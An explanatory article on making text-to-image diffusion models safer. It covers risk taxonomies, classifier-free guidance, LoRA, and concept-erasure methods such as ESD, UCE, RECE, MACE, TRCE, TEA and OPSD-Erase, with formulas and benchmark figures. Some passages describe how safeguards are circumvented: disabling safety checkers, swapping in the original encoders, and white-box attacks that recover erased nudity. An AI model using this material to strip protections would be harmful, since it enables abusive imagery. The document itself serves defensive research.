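# Safety alignment of text-to-image models across several kinds of risk

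## What can go wrong with an image generator, and where can a safety method act?

A text-to-image model turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Most models in the safety literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The best-known open one is Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from 2023 and 2024 that Stable Diffusion and the commercial service Midjourney each had more than 10 million users and together had produced more than a billion images.

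Image generators can produce sexual, violent or hateful images, repeat stereotypes, and copy a protected character or a real face. Safety alignment is any change to a generator, or to how it samples, that makes such output less likely while the generator still serves harmless requests. Researchers have focused much of their effort on one form, concept erasure, which aims to stop a model from producing one named thing, such as nudity or a certain cartoon character. Whether this approach can handle every kind of harm depends partly on how the generator works and partly on how the harms differ.

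### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion uses three components to turn a prompt such as "a doctor talking to a patient" into an image: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions, so the embedding of "doctor" already reflects how doctors look in captioned photographs.

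The denoising network, which has a shape called a U-Net, begins with pure noise. At each step it predicts the noise in what it has been given, and the sampler removes part of it. Zhang and colleagues used 50 such steps for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The network acquires this skill in training, where developers add known noise to real pictures and reduce the error

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2$$

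Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy, compressed picture at step $t$, $c$ is the text embeddings and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the whole process into this compressed "latent" space because working on full-size pixels takes far more computing. After the last step, the decoder turns the result into pixels in one pass.

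The text reaches the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the unfinished picture. The keys $K$ and values $V$ are each computed by multiplying the text embeddings by a learned matrix, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The layer compares every location in the picture with every token, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to that location. A patch that is turning into a white coat will probably give "doctor" a large weight. Safety edits often target the key and value matrices because every word of the prompt passes through them.

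These components are not very large by current standards. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives about 860 million parameters for Stable Diffusion's U-Net and 123 million for its text encoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor with a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder, and Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer. A method written for the layers of version 1.4 may therefore need rewriting before it can run on a newer model. Researchers still use version 1.4 regardless. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (August 2026) reports results on it alongside Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium.

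The prompt did not specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, so the network fills these in based on what appeared together in its training pictures. *SPQR* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark, traces unsafe output to unsafe meaning in the text embeddings and biased correlations in the training data. Either can lead to unsafe output even when the prompt is harmless.

### Classifier-free guidance

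A diffusion model that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to strengthen its pull, and several safety methods reuse their formula. During training they blank out the condition (here, the prompt) at random for some of the examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. During sampling the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

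$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

The bracketed term is the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans use $w = \alpha - 1$ instead.) At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect. At $\alpha = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1 the sampler goes beyond that prediction, further from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 at $\alpha = 7$, which gives seven times the prediction with the prompt minus six times the prediction without it. According to *Generative Models* (2026), DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted this technique.

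The name comes from an older method that needed a separate image classifier to guide generation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy picture $z$ fits the prompt $c$ is proportional to $p(z|c)/p(z)$, so if the predictions were perfect, the bracket would give the direction that raises an imaginary classifier's probability of a match. Ho and Salimans warn that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any classifier. They also found that stronger guidance improves individual samples but makes the whole set less varied, which is relevant to social bias because that bias concerns variety across images.

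For safety work the useful feature is that the formula accepts other text. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the version with a negative prompt, where a description of unwanted content replaces the blank:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon^{+} + \phi\,(\epsilon^{+} - \epsilon^{-})$$

With "nudity" as the negative prompt, $\epsilon^{-}$ is the prediction for nudity, and $\phi$ sets how far each step moves away from it. Safety guidance builds on this method without changing the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, instead trained the network to reproduce the steered prediction, which built the steering into the weights. Not every newer generator allows steering through guidance, however. Zhang and colleagues ran one of their eight models, HiDream-I1-dev, with guidance switched off.

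### The harms and how they differ

Companies publish rules on what users may not make with their image generators, and researchers derive many of their risk categories from those rules. Zhang and colleagues read the policies of seven platforms and companies and identified six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, also started from policies and regulations but chose three domains: toxicity, which covers most of those six categories; fairness, which covers gender, age and race; and privacy, which covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, worked from the research literature and chose three categories: discrimination and exclusion, harmful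 misuse, and misinformation and disinformation.

The lists differ in how they classify risks and which ones they include. Zhang and colleagues classify a portrait of a president as politically sensitive, while Li and colleagues treat it as a privacy matter. Zhang and colleagues leave out social bias, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover deepfakes. Apart from deception, most of the risks in these lists fit into five groups.

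| Risk category | Typical content | What settles whether there is harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Sexual, violent, hateful, harassing, disturbing or illegal scenes | The picture, read against a policy |
| Social bias | Lopsided or stereotyped portrayal by gender, age or race | The mix across many pictures, compared with a chosen target |
| Copyright and trademarks | Cartoon characters, logos, possibly an artist's style | Who holds the rights and what they have allowed |
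| Likeness and personal data | Real people, identity documents | Consent, and what the picture is for |
| Political content | Leaders, satire, political symbols | The rules of the platform or country |

The right-hand column matters most for the choice of method. A picture of a stabbing is harmful by itself, meaning that a person or an automatic classifier (a detector) can judge it from that image alone. Where to draw the line is still a matter of policy, and researchers do not always draw it consistently. Zhang and colleagues define explicit pornography by an "intent to arouse", yet the reason their annotators gave most often in that category covers exposed bodies "regardless of context or artistic intent". Their definition of bloody content includes medical and anatomical pictures, so a method that scores well on that category may be suppressing those pictures along with gore.

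Bias can appear across many images even when no single image is objectionable. If a hundred runs of "a doctor talking to a patient" give 95 male doctors, a detector that checks one image at a time will miss the imbalance. Li and colleagues therefore score toxicity and privacy image by image but score fairness only on the distribution over many images. *PopAlign* (2024) also describes fairness as a match between the samples and a desired distribution over attributes such as gender and race.

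Someone also has to choose that distribution. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) treat fairness as "a distributional alignment problem" in which the user sets the target. They show that the target need not be an equal split by steering age to 75% young and 25% old. For doctors, an even split, a country's actual workforce and a deliberately corrective mix are all defensible targets, and we cannot choose between them by measurement. Erasing a concept would not correct the skew, because a model that could no longer draw male doctors would be just as skewed.

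A problem can fall on both sides of this boundary. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its generator, notes that some models oversexualise women and girls. This is a statistical pattern, but it can also make a single picture offensive.

Whether an image infringes copyright depends on facts that the image doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues define both of their copyright subcategories by "unauthorized" use, but a rights holder and a stranger could produce identical images. In practice, their annotators marked an image as infringing when it showed a clearly recognisable character. A detector can check for that, but a recognisable character isn't necessarily unauthorised. "Alice" is among the twenty most telling keywords for their cartoon characters, and the name could refer to a Disney film or to an 1865 book whose copyright expired long ago. Similarly, a portrait made with the sitter's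 consent can look exactly like one made without it.

Political content is the most loosely defined group. Zhang and colleagues include in it any image of a political leader or public official, including official portraits, and pictures that criticise a government through metaphor. A platform may have reasons to refuse such requests, but it is hard to call an official portrait harmful in the way the stabbing is.

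Risks are also hard to sort because categories overlap and intent varies. About one in six of the 6,432 prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* carries more than one label. *Imagen 3* separates deliberate misuse from failures in ordinary use, as when a harmless prompt yields a stereotype or an unwanted sexual image. Blocking dangerous words can help against misuse, but the prompts behind ordinary failures may not contain any.

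### Where a safety method can act

The path from training to finished picture offers six places to intervene.

- Training data: developers can remove unwanted pictures before the model ever learns from them.
- Prompt: a filter can refuse a risky request, or a language model can rewrite it.
- Text encoder: further training can give a harmful phrase nearly the same embedding as a harmless one.
- Denoising weights: an edit or further training can change what the U-Net draws in response to an embedding.
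- Sampling: safety guidance can steer each step away from harmful content without touching the weights.
- Finished image: a detector can inspect the result and withhold it.

Filtering the training data requires expensive retraining if the model already exists, and the retrained model can still produce unwanted content. Stability AI used 150,000 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues then tested it and version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts from a set meant to elicit inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also complained that quality had dropped, but the filtering may not have caused this, since the two models were trained on different data.

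A method's effects also depend on whether it changes the text encoder or the denoising weights. Kim and Qi point out that a repaired text encoder can be reused in any other generator with the same encoder. Within the U-Net, Gandikota and colleagues found that cross-attention layers contribute to generating a car when the prompt contains the word "car", while the other layers contribute whether or not it does. They therefore changed cross-attention to remove an artist's style, which users request by name, and the other layers to remove nudity, which often appears without being mentioned in the prompt.

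All such methods assume that the model stores a concept at least partly apart from its other knowledge, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) state in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. They define a concept as any meaningful unit that a model can generate, with examples ranging from the Eiffel Tower to "violence" and "freedom". The assumption seems more likely to hold for the Eiffel Tower than for freedom.

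The literature groups these interventions in several ways, and the labels can mislead. *When Safety Collides* (2026) divides them into filtering, model editing and safety guidance. Kim and Qi's survey divides erasure into fine-tuning, direct calculation of new weights, and intervention during sampling. The method MACE combines training with direct calculation. Kim and Qi classify it as direct calculation, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning.

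For a company that runs its generator on its own servers, filters on the prompt and the finished image may be quite effective, because customers cannot disable them. People who download the model can. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, and Gandikota and colleagues observe that it is easy to disable when both code and weights are public. Li and colleagues switched off the safety checker in every model that had one so that they could collect unsafe images for their research. Users can also avoid safety guidance, which is part of the sampling code, by running different code. Only changes to the weights, made through the training data or later editing, remain whatever code the user runs. This is the main argument for working inside the model. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further, so Gandikota and colleagues were too confident when they wrote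 that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new data or towards a new objective. In its full form it adjusts every weight, so each new version takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a lighter way for language models, and image generators now use it too. They freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn only a correction, written as the product of two thin matrices:

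$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, and together they hold 6,144 numbers, about one per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

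A LoRA correction can stay in its own file or be added to the main weights, and subtracting it removes it again. A safety correction that ships as a separate file is therefore as easy to leave out as a filter, so developers who want it to stay have to merge it into the weights they publish. Even then, users can add their own LoRA modules. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing supply of ready-made modules on Civitai and Hugging Face. Someone who adds one to get a watercolour look may change the same layers that a safety method edited, without intending to undo the safety edit.

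## How do concept erasure and model editing work?

Concept erasure methods differ mainly in which weights they change and what the model draws in place of the erased concept. Most build on one of two approaches from 2023. One trains the denoising network to steer away from a concept, and the other recalculates the cross-attention matrices so that the concept's name has the same effect as a harmless phrase. Researchers developed both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Later methods outperform them but still reuse their formulas.

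### Training away from a concept: ESD

Classifier-free guidance pushes a picture towards its prompt. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, reverses the push and trains it into the weights. The aim is a new model whose images follow the distribution

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ is the probability it assigns to $x$ showing the concept $c$. Dividing by $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ makes images of the concept rarer relative to others, and $\eta$ controls how much rarer.

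Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real image, but the network's noise predictions indicate the direction in which they rise. Rewriting the formula in terms of those predictions gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

The left-hand side is what the new model should predict for a noisy picture when the prompt names the concept. Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$ without a prompt and $\epsilon_c$ with the concept as the prompt. The bracket is how much the concept's name changes the prediction. ESD subtracts a multiple of this difference where guidance adds one, so the target is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $\alpha = -\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the target is $2\epsilon_{\text{blank}} - \epsilon_c$.

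Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model in training partly denoises a picture, with the concept as its prompt.
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in that half-finished picture twice, with and without the prompt, and the code combines the two predictions into the target.
3. The code adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the new model's prediction and the target.

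Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds with one picture each. They needed no photographs, because the original model's own predictions supply the training signal.

ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, removed Van Gogh's style mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, also removed some of his style from pictures made in other artists' styles.

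ESD's target moves the model away from a concept without specifying what to generate instead. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ESD to erase celebrities, and fewer of the resulting pictures contained a face at all. A user who asks for an erased actor would presumably prefer a picture of somebody else. Kim and Qi describe another 2023 method, Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat the erased concept like a broader category, called an anchor. Most later methods specify a replacement of this kind, and researchers now use ESD mostly as a baseline.

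### Rewriting cross-attention in one calculation: UCE

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that requires no training. The key and value matrices in cross-attention multiply each text embedding, so if we know which outputs we want for which embeddings, we can solve for the matrices.

An earlier editing method, TIME, already worked this way, but it restrained every change to the matrix equally. An edit meant to make more doctors female could therefore change teachers as well. UCE adds an explicit list of concepts to preserve:

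$$\min_W \; \sum_{c \in E} \|Wc - v_c\|^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \|Wp - W_0\,p\|^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to edit and $P$ is the list to preserve, with each concept represented by an embedding. The first sum measures how far the new matrix $W$'s output for each edited concept $c$ is from the target output $v_c$. The second measures how far $W$'s output for each preserved concept $p$ is from the old matrix $W_0$'s output.

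The choice of $v_c$ determines what the edit does. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues set it to the old output for "art". For nudity they used the old output for an empty prompt. (With a target that mixes in attributes such as gender, the same formula can address social bias.)

Since the objective is a sum of squares and $W$ enters linearly, the minimum is where the derivative is zero. Solving for $W$ gives

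$$W = \Big(\sum_{c \in E} v_c\,c^T + W_0 \sum_{p \in P} pp^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{c \in E} cc^T + \sum_{p \in P} pp^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The first factor pairs each desired output with the embedding that should trigger it. The second corrects for overlap between the embeddings. UCE uses the formula to compute new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers and replaces the old ones with them.

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings point in enough different directions. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) guarantee an inverse by adding a small penalty on any change to $W$. In their tests on one graphics card, UCE took 1.2 seconds and changed 2.23% of the U-Net's weights, while ESD took 3,720 seconds and changed about 95%.

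### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the layer has one output, with old weights $W_0 = (1, 1)$. We want to erase the concept $c = (1, 0)$ by changing its output from 1 to 0. We also want to preserve the old output of $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$.

The first factor is

$$0 \cdot (1, 0) + 1.4 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12)$$

The matrix to invert is

$$cc^T + pp^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

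and its inverse is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the two gives the new weights:

$$W = (0.84 - 0.84,\; -0.63 + 2.38) = (0, 1.75)$$

Both listed embeddings now give exactly the outputs we specified. The results for the unlisted ones are worse. The last column below shows the outputs after we add the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ to the preserve list and solve again.

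| Embedding | Role | Old output | After the edit | With the neighbour also preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Erase | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Preserve | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.56 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Neighbour of the erased concept | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| (0, 1) | Unrelated to the erased concept | 1 | 1.75 | 1.89 |

The neighbour loses a quarter of its output because it points in nearly the same direction as the erased concept. The embedding $(0, 1)$ is orthogonal to the erased concept, yet its output rises by 75%, because the edit removed the first weight and the second had to grow to keep $(0.6, 0.8)$ at 1.4. Adding the neighbour to the list helps only partly, because two weights must now satisfy three constraints. The least-squares solution misses all three slightly, so it no longer erases the concept completely.

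Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so there is far more room, but long lists of erasures can still use it up. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the model's FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, close to the original 14.49. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.40 and CLIPScore fell from 31.32 to 21.06. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well.

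The algebra suggests another contributing cause, which is that a single matrix has to meet more incompatible targets as the number of erasures grows. The old matrix already meets every preservation target, so conflicts arise only from the erasures.

### Erasing what the first edit missed: RECE

After UCE has redirected "nudity" to the empty prompt, the word produces landscapes and other unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues showed that the model can still draw nudity, given a different embedding. They looked for an embedding $u$ that has the same effect in the edited layers as $c$, the embedding of "nudity", had in the original ones:

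$$\min_u \; \|Wu - W_0\,c\|^2 + \lambda\|u\|^2$$

Here $W$ is all the edited key and value matrices stacked into one tall matrix, and $W_0$ is the same stack of the original ones. This is least squares again, now with the embedding as the unknown, and the solution is

$$u = (\lambda I + W^TW)^{-1}\,W^TW_0\,c$$

In the worked example, the edited weights are $(0, 1.75)$, and the erased concept gave an output of 1 before the edit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Gong and colleagues used for nudity, the formula gives $u = (0, 0.55)$. The output for $u$ is 0.97, which almost fully restores the old signal.

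Their method, RECE, repeatedly finds such an embedding and erases it with the UCE formula. The penalty $\lambda\|u\|^2$ keeps the embedding short, because erasing a long one would change the matrices more and damage unrelated pictures. Extra rounds can also damage unrelated pictures, so Gong and colleagues stopped after three. From the fourth round on, the embeddings that the formula found no longer produced nudity, so erasing them would have lowered quality without any benefit.

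RECE takes 3.4 seconds and changes the same 2.23% of the weights as UCE. On the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

RECE held up less well against deliberate attacks. Ring-A-Bell, which builds prompts without access to the model, succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 33% against UCE. But UnlearnDiff and P4D, which use the model's weights to search for a prompt, each succeeded about 65% of the time. This may be because each round of RECE closes only the one gap that a least-squares formula finds in the cross-attention matrices, while those attacks search through the whole generator.

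### One small module for each concept: MACE

UCE and RECE edit the embedding of the concept's name. But the text encoder's own attention layers mix information between words, so the surrounding embeddings also contain information about the concept. Lu and colleagues showed this by replacing the embedding of the word "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker. The model still drew a puppy.

Their method, MACE, works in three stages, and the first removes these traces. To erase "airplane", for example, a UCE-style calculation adjusts the key and value matrices so that the surrounding words in a prompt give the outputs they would give if "sky" replaced "airplane". It leaves the word "airplane" itself alone.

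Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each concept to deal with the name itself. Lu and colleagues generated eight pictures of the concept and used a segmentation model to mark where it appears in each. They then trained the LoRA to minimise

$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \|A_{t,l}^{i} \odot M\|_F^2$$

$A_{t,l}^i$ is the attention map in layer $l$ at step $t$, which records how strongly each location in the picture responds to token $i$. $S$ is the set of tokens in the concept's name, and $M$ is the mask of the marked region. Reducing this sum weakens the link between the name and the part of the picture where the concept would appear. Fifty training steps were enough for each concept.

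Lu and colleagues concentrated this training on the later, less noisy sampling steps because they wanted to erase Bill Clinton without affecting Bill Murray. In the early steps, a portrait is still a vague outline that could become almost anyone.

The last stage merges the LoRAs. Averaging them would be simple, but they interfere with each other. MACE instead solves for one matrix $W^*$ that reproduces what each LoRA does to its own concept:

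$$\min_{W^*} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \|W^* e_j^f - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_j^f\|_2^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{j} \|W^* e_j^p - W e_j^p\|_2^2$$

$W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the matrix after the first stage, and $\Delta W_i$ is the LoRA for concept $i$. The embeddings $e_j^f$ come from prompts about the erased concepts, and $e_j^p$ come from ordinary prompts. As with UCE, the solution takes a single calculation.

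Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, switching on the stages one after another. They then measured how often a celebrity detector recognised the erased people and 100 others whom the model was supposed to keep.

| Version | Erased people recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First stage only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With LoRAs, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
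| With LoRAs, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, with training focused on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging removed the target celebrities but also most of the others. The choice of steps mattered about as much as the merging method. That choice may matter less elsewhere, since Lu and colleagues report only small gains from it when the erased names share no words with the names to be kept. They also found that overall performance fell as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, and they doubt that the method would extend to thousands.

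### Text first, then picture: TRCE

A prompt can call for a sexual image without using any sexual word, which leaves no keyword to edit. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits the end-of-text marker. CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so this last marker's embedding can carry the meaning of the whole prompt.

They asked GPT-4o for 20 synonyms of the unwanted concept and placed each in 15 sentence templates. They paired each of the resulting 300 unsafe prompts with a safe version, such as one about a person wearing clothes. The UCE formula then edits the model so that the marker from each unsafe prompt produces the same output as the marker from its safe version. Editing the marker worked far better than editing keywords. On 931 real user prompts tagged as sexual, a detector found nudity in 22.8% of images after the keyword edit and 5.1% after the marker edit.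 On attack prompts, it found nudity in 53.1% after the keyword edit and 9.8% after the marker edit.

The second stage of TRCE trains the U-Net on the picture side. It changes only the self-attention layers and the query matrices, which process the unfinished picture rather than the prompt. For a half-finished unsafe picture, the original U-Net makes two strongly guided predictions, $f_{\text{safe}}$ with the safe prompt and $f_{\text{unsafe}}$ with the unsafe one. Training then minimises

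$$\max\left(\|\hat{\epsilon} - f_{\text{safe}}\|_2^2 - \|\hat{\epsilon} - f_{\text{unsafe}}\|_2^2 + m,\; 0\right)$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction of the model in training. The loss reaches zero once this prediction is closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one by the margin $m$. ESD only pushes away from the concept, whereas this loss also pulls towards something. A further term keeps the model's predictions without a prompt close to the original's.

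Neither stage is enough by itself. On the 931 prompts, the rate fell from 34.7% for the original model to 5.1% with the text stage alone, 13.9% with the picture stage alone and 1.3% with both. Chen and colleagues explain that any unsafe meaning left in the text brings the unsafe content back later in sampling, whatever the early steps did.

The TRCE and MACE papers agree that outlines form before details, but TRCE trains on the first half of the sampling steps, which MACE largely avoids. The kind of concept being erased may explain the difference. Images of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray can share an outline, so early changes affect both. Clothed and unclothed figures probably diverge sooner, so a small early change can redirect the picture without altering much else. Neither paper tests this explanation.

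### From U-Nets to newer models

Many newer generators use a transformer and predict a velocity instead of noise. The velocity describes how the noisy picture should change at that moment to become a clean one, and the sampler takes a small step in that direction. Predicting velocity in this way is called flow matching.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. That seems true of the original code but not of the idea, because *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss that uses velocities instead of noise predictions. Similarly, *Mosaic* (2026) applies MACE's merging formula to the linear layers of a transformer. Other work departs further from the older methods, such as *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which treats erasure in flow-matching models as optimising a reward.

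### Retraining only the text encoder: TEA

A method that does not modify the denoising network does not need rewriting when that network changes. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) train only the text encoder, so that prompts with the unwanted concept produce embeddings like those of harmless prompts. They used GPT-5.3 Instant to write 50 prompts involving nudity and five harmless counterparts for each, making 250 pairs. For example, "Nude woman standing in lake" is paired with "lakeside walk in activewear".

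Training alternates between two networks. A small classifier learns to tell, from a single token's embedding, whether it came from an unsafe prompt or a harmless one. The text encoder then changes so that the classifier takes the unsafe tokens for harmless ones. The encoder's full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$$

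$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the classifier still detects the unsafe tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$ is the average cosine distance between the new and original embeddings of the harmless prompts, and it keeps the new embeddings close to the originals.

Farashah and colleagues justify the design with a bound:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

$R_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the probability that an unsafe prompt yields an image with the concept, and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ is that probability for a harmless prompt. The divergence $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two sets of embeddings, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If no classifier can separate them, the generator must treat both sets alike, so the unsafe prompts are no riskier than the harmless ones.

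The bound is correct, but it covers only unsafe prompts like those in the training set, and attackers can choose others. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee TEA's resistance to attacks, which Farashah and colleagues found by experiment.

Their experiments also support what MACE and TRCE suggested about which tokens in a prompt carry a concept. When Farashah and colleagues trained on only the words that name the concept, an attack called MMA succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when they trained on every token. The wording of the harmless prompts mattered less. When they deleted the offending words instead of adding clothes, MMA's success rate rose only to 4.0%.

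TEA trains in about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adds nothing to generation time. It reduced the average attack success rate across three sets of prompts from 92.6% to 1.1%, compared with 32.6% for ESD and 43.4% for UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, it reduced the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%.

Farashah and colleagues then loaded two of the encoders trained for 3.5-large into FLUX.1-dev, a different transformer model with the same types of text encoder. Without further training, FLUX.1-dev's rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining failures were false alarms, where the detector reacted to bare shoulders on clothed people. Even so, the encoders clearly protect less well when moved to a new generator.

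Because TEA changes only the text encoders, anyone who has downloaded a protected model could undo the protection by putting back the original CLIP and T5 encoders, which are public. Farashah and colleagues do not consider attackers who modify the weights. TEA therefore suits a company that hosts its own generator better than one that publishes its weights.

### Training on the states the model visits: OPSD-Erase

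Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, focus on published weights and return to the denoising network. They argue that most earlier methods share a flaw. A sampler works through a chain of unfinished pictures, each made from the one before. An edit changes this chain, so the model has to handle unfinished pictures that were not used to calculate or train the edit.

Their remedy is to train on the pictures that the edited model itself produces along the way, which machine learning researchers call on-policy training. Each round starts from pure noise and lets the model in training run through a full chain of ten steps, with a prompt $c_1$ that asks for the unwanted concept. At every unfinished picture $x_{t_j}$ in this chain, a frozen copy of the original computes the step it would take with a safe prompt $c_2$. Training minimises the difference:

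$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_\theta(x_{t_j}, c_1) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_j}, c_2)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the next unfinished picture after one sampling step. The same loss, with an ordinary prompt in place of both $c_1$ and $c_2$, keeps the outputs for harmless requests close to the original model's. The trained weights are LoRA modules on the attention layers. Because the loss compares the results of sampling steps, the same procedure works for models that predict noise and models that predict velocity.

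To test their diagnosis, Zheng and colleagues measured this step-by-step error during generation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Errors grew for Concept Ablation, which learns from a fixed set of pictures made by the original model, as the edited model's generation steps moved away from the original's. UCE and SPM, an adapter-based method, had sizeable errors throughout, while OPSD-Erase's errors stayed low.

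This is good evidence against the three methods tested, but the diagnosis fits ESD less well. ESD already trained on half-finished pictures from the model being trained, and Zheng and colleagues left it out of this test. Their method's advantage over ESD may come more from having a safe target and supervising every step in the chain. *FlowErase-OPD* had also used on-policy training for erasure in flow-matching models three months earlier.

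OPSD-Erase nevertheless has the best results of the methods described here on the 931 sexual prompts. Zheng and colleagues report nudity in 0.5% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 1.3% for TRCE, 6.3% for RECE, 7.1% for MACE, 8.2% for UCE and 31.2% for ESD. They took some of the older figures from the TRCE study. They did not test TEA, and Farashah and colleagues did not test OPSD-Erase, so we don't know which works better.

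On Z-Image, a flow-matching model from 2025, the rate fell from 10.6% to 1.1% with OPSD-Erase and to 1.8% with an adapted version of ESD. The two methods differed more in a test with everyday objects. Zheng and colleagues trained Z-Image to draw dogs instead of cats, then reworded the prompts and wrote half of them in Chinese. Cats still appeared in 52% of images after the ESD-style training and in 0.5% after OPSD-Erase.

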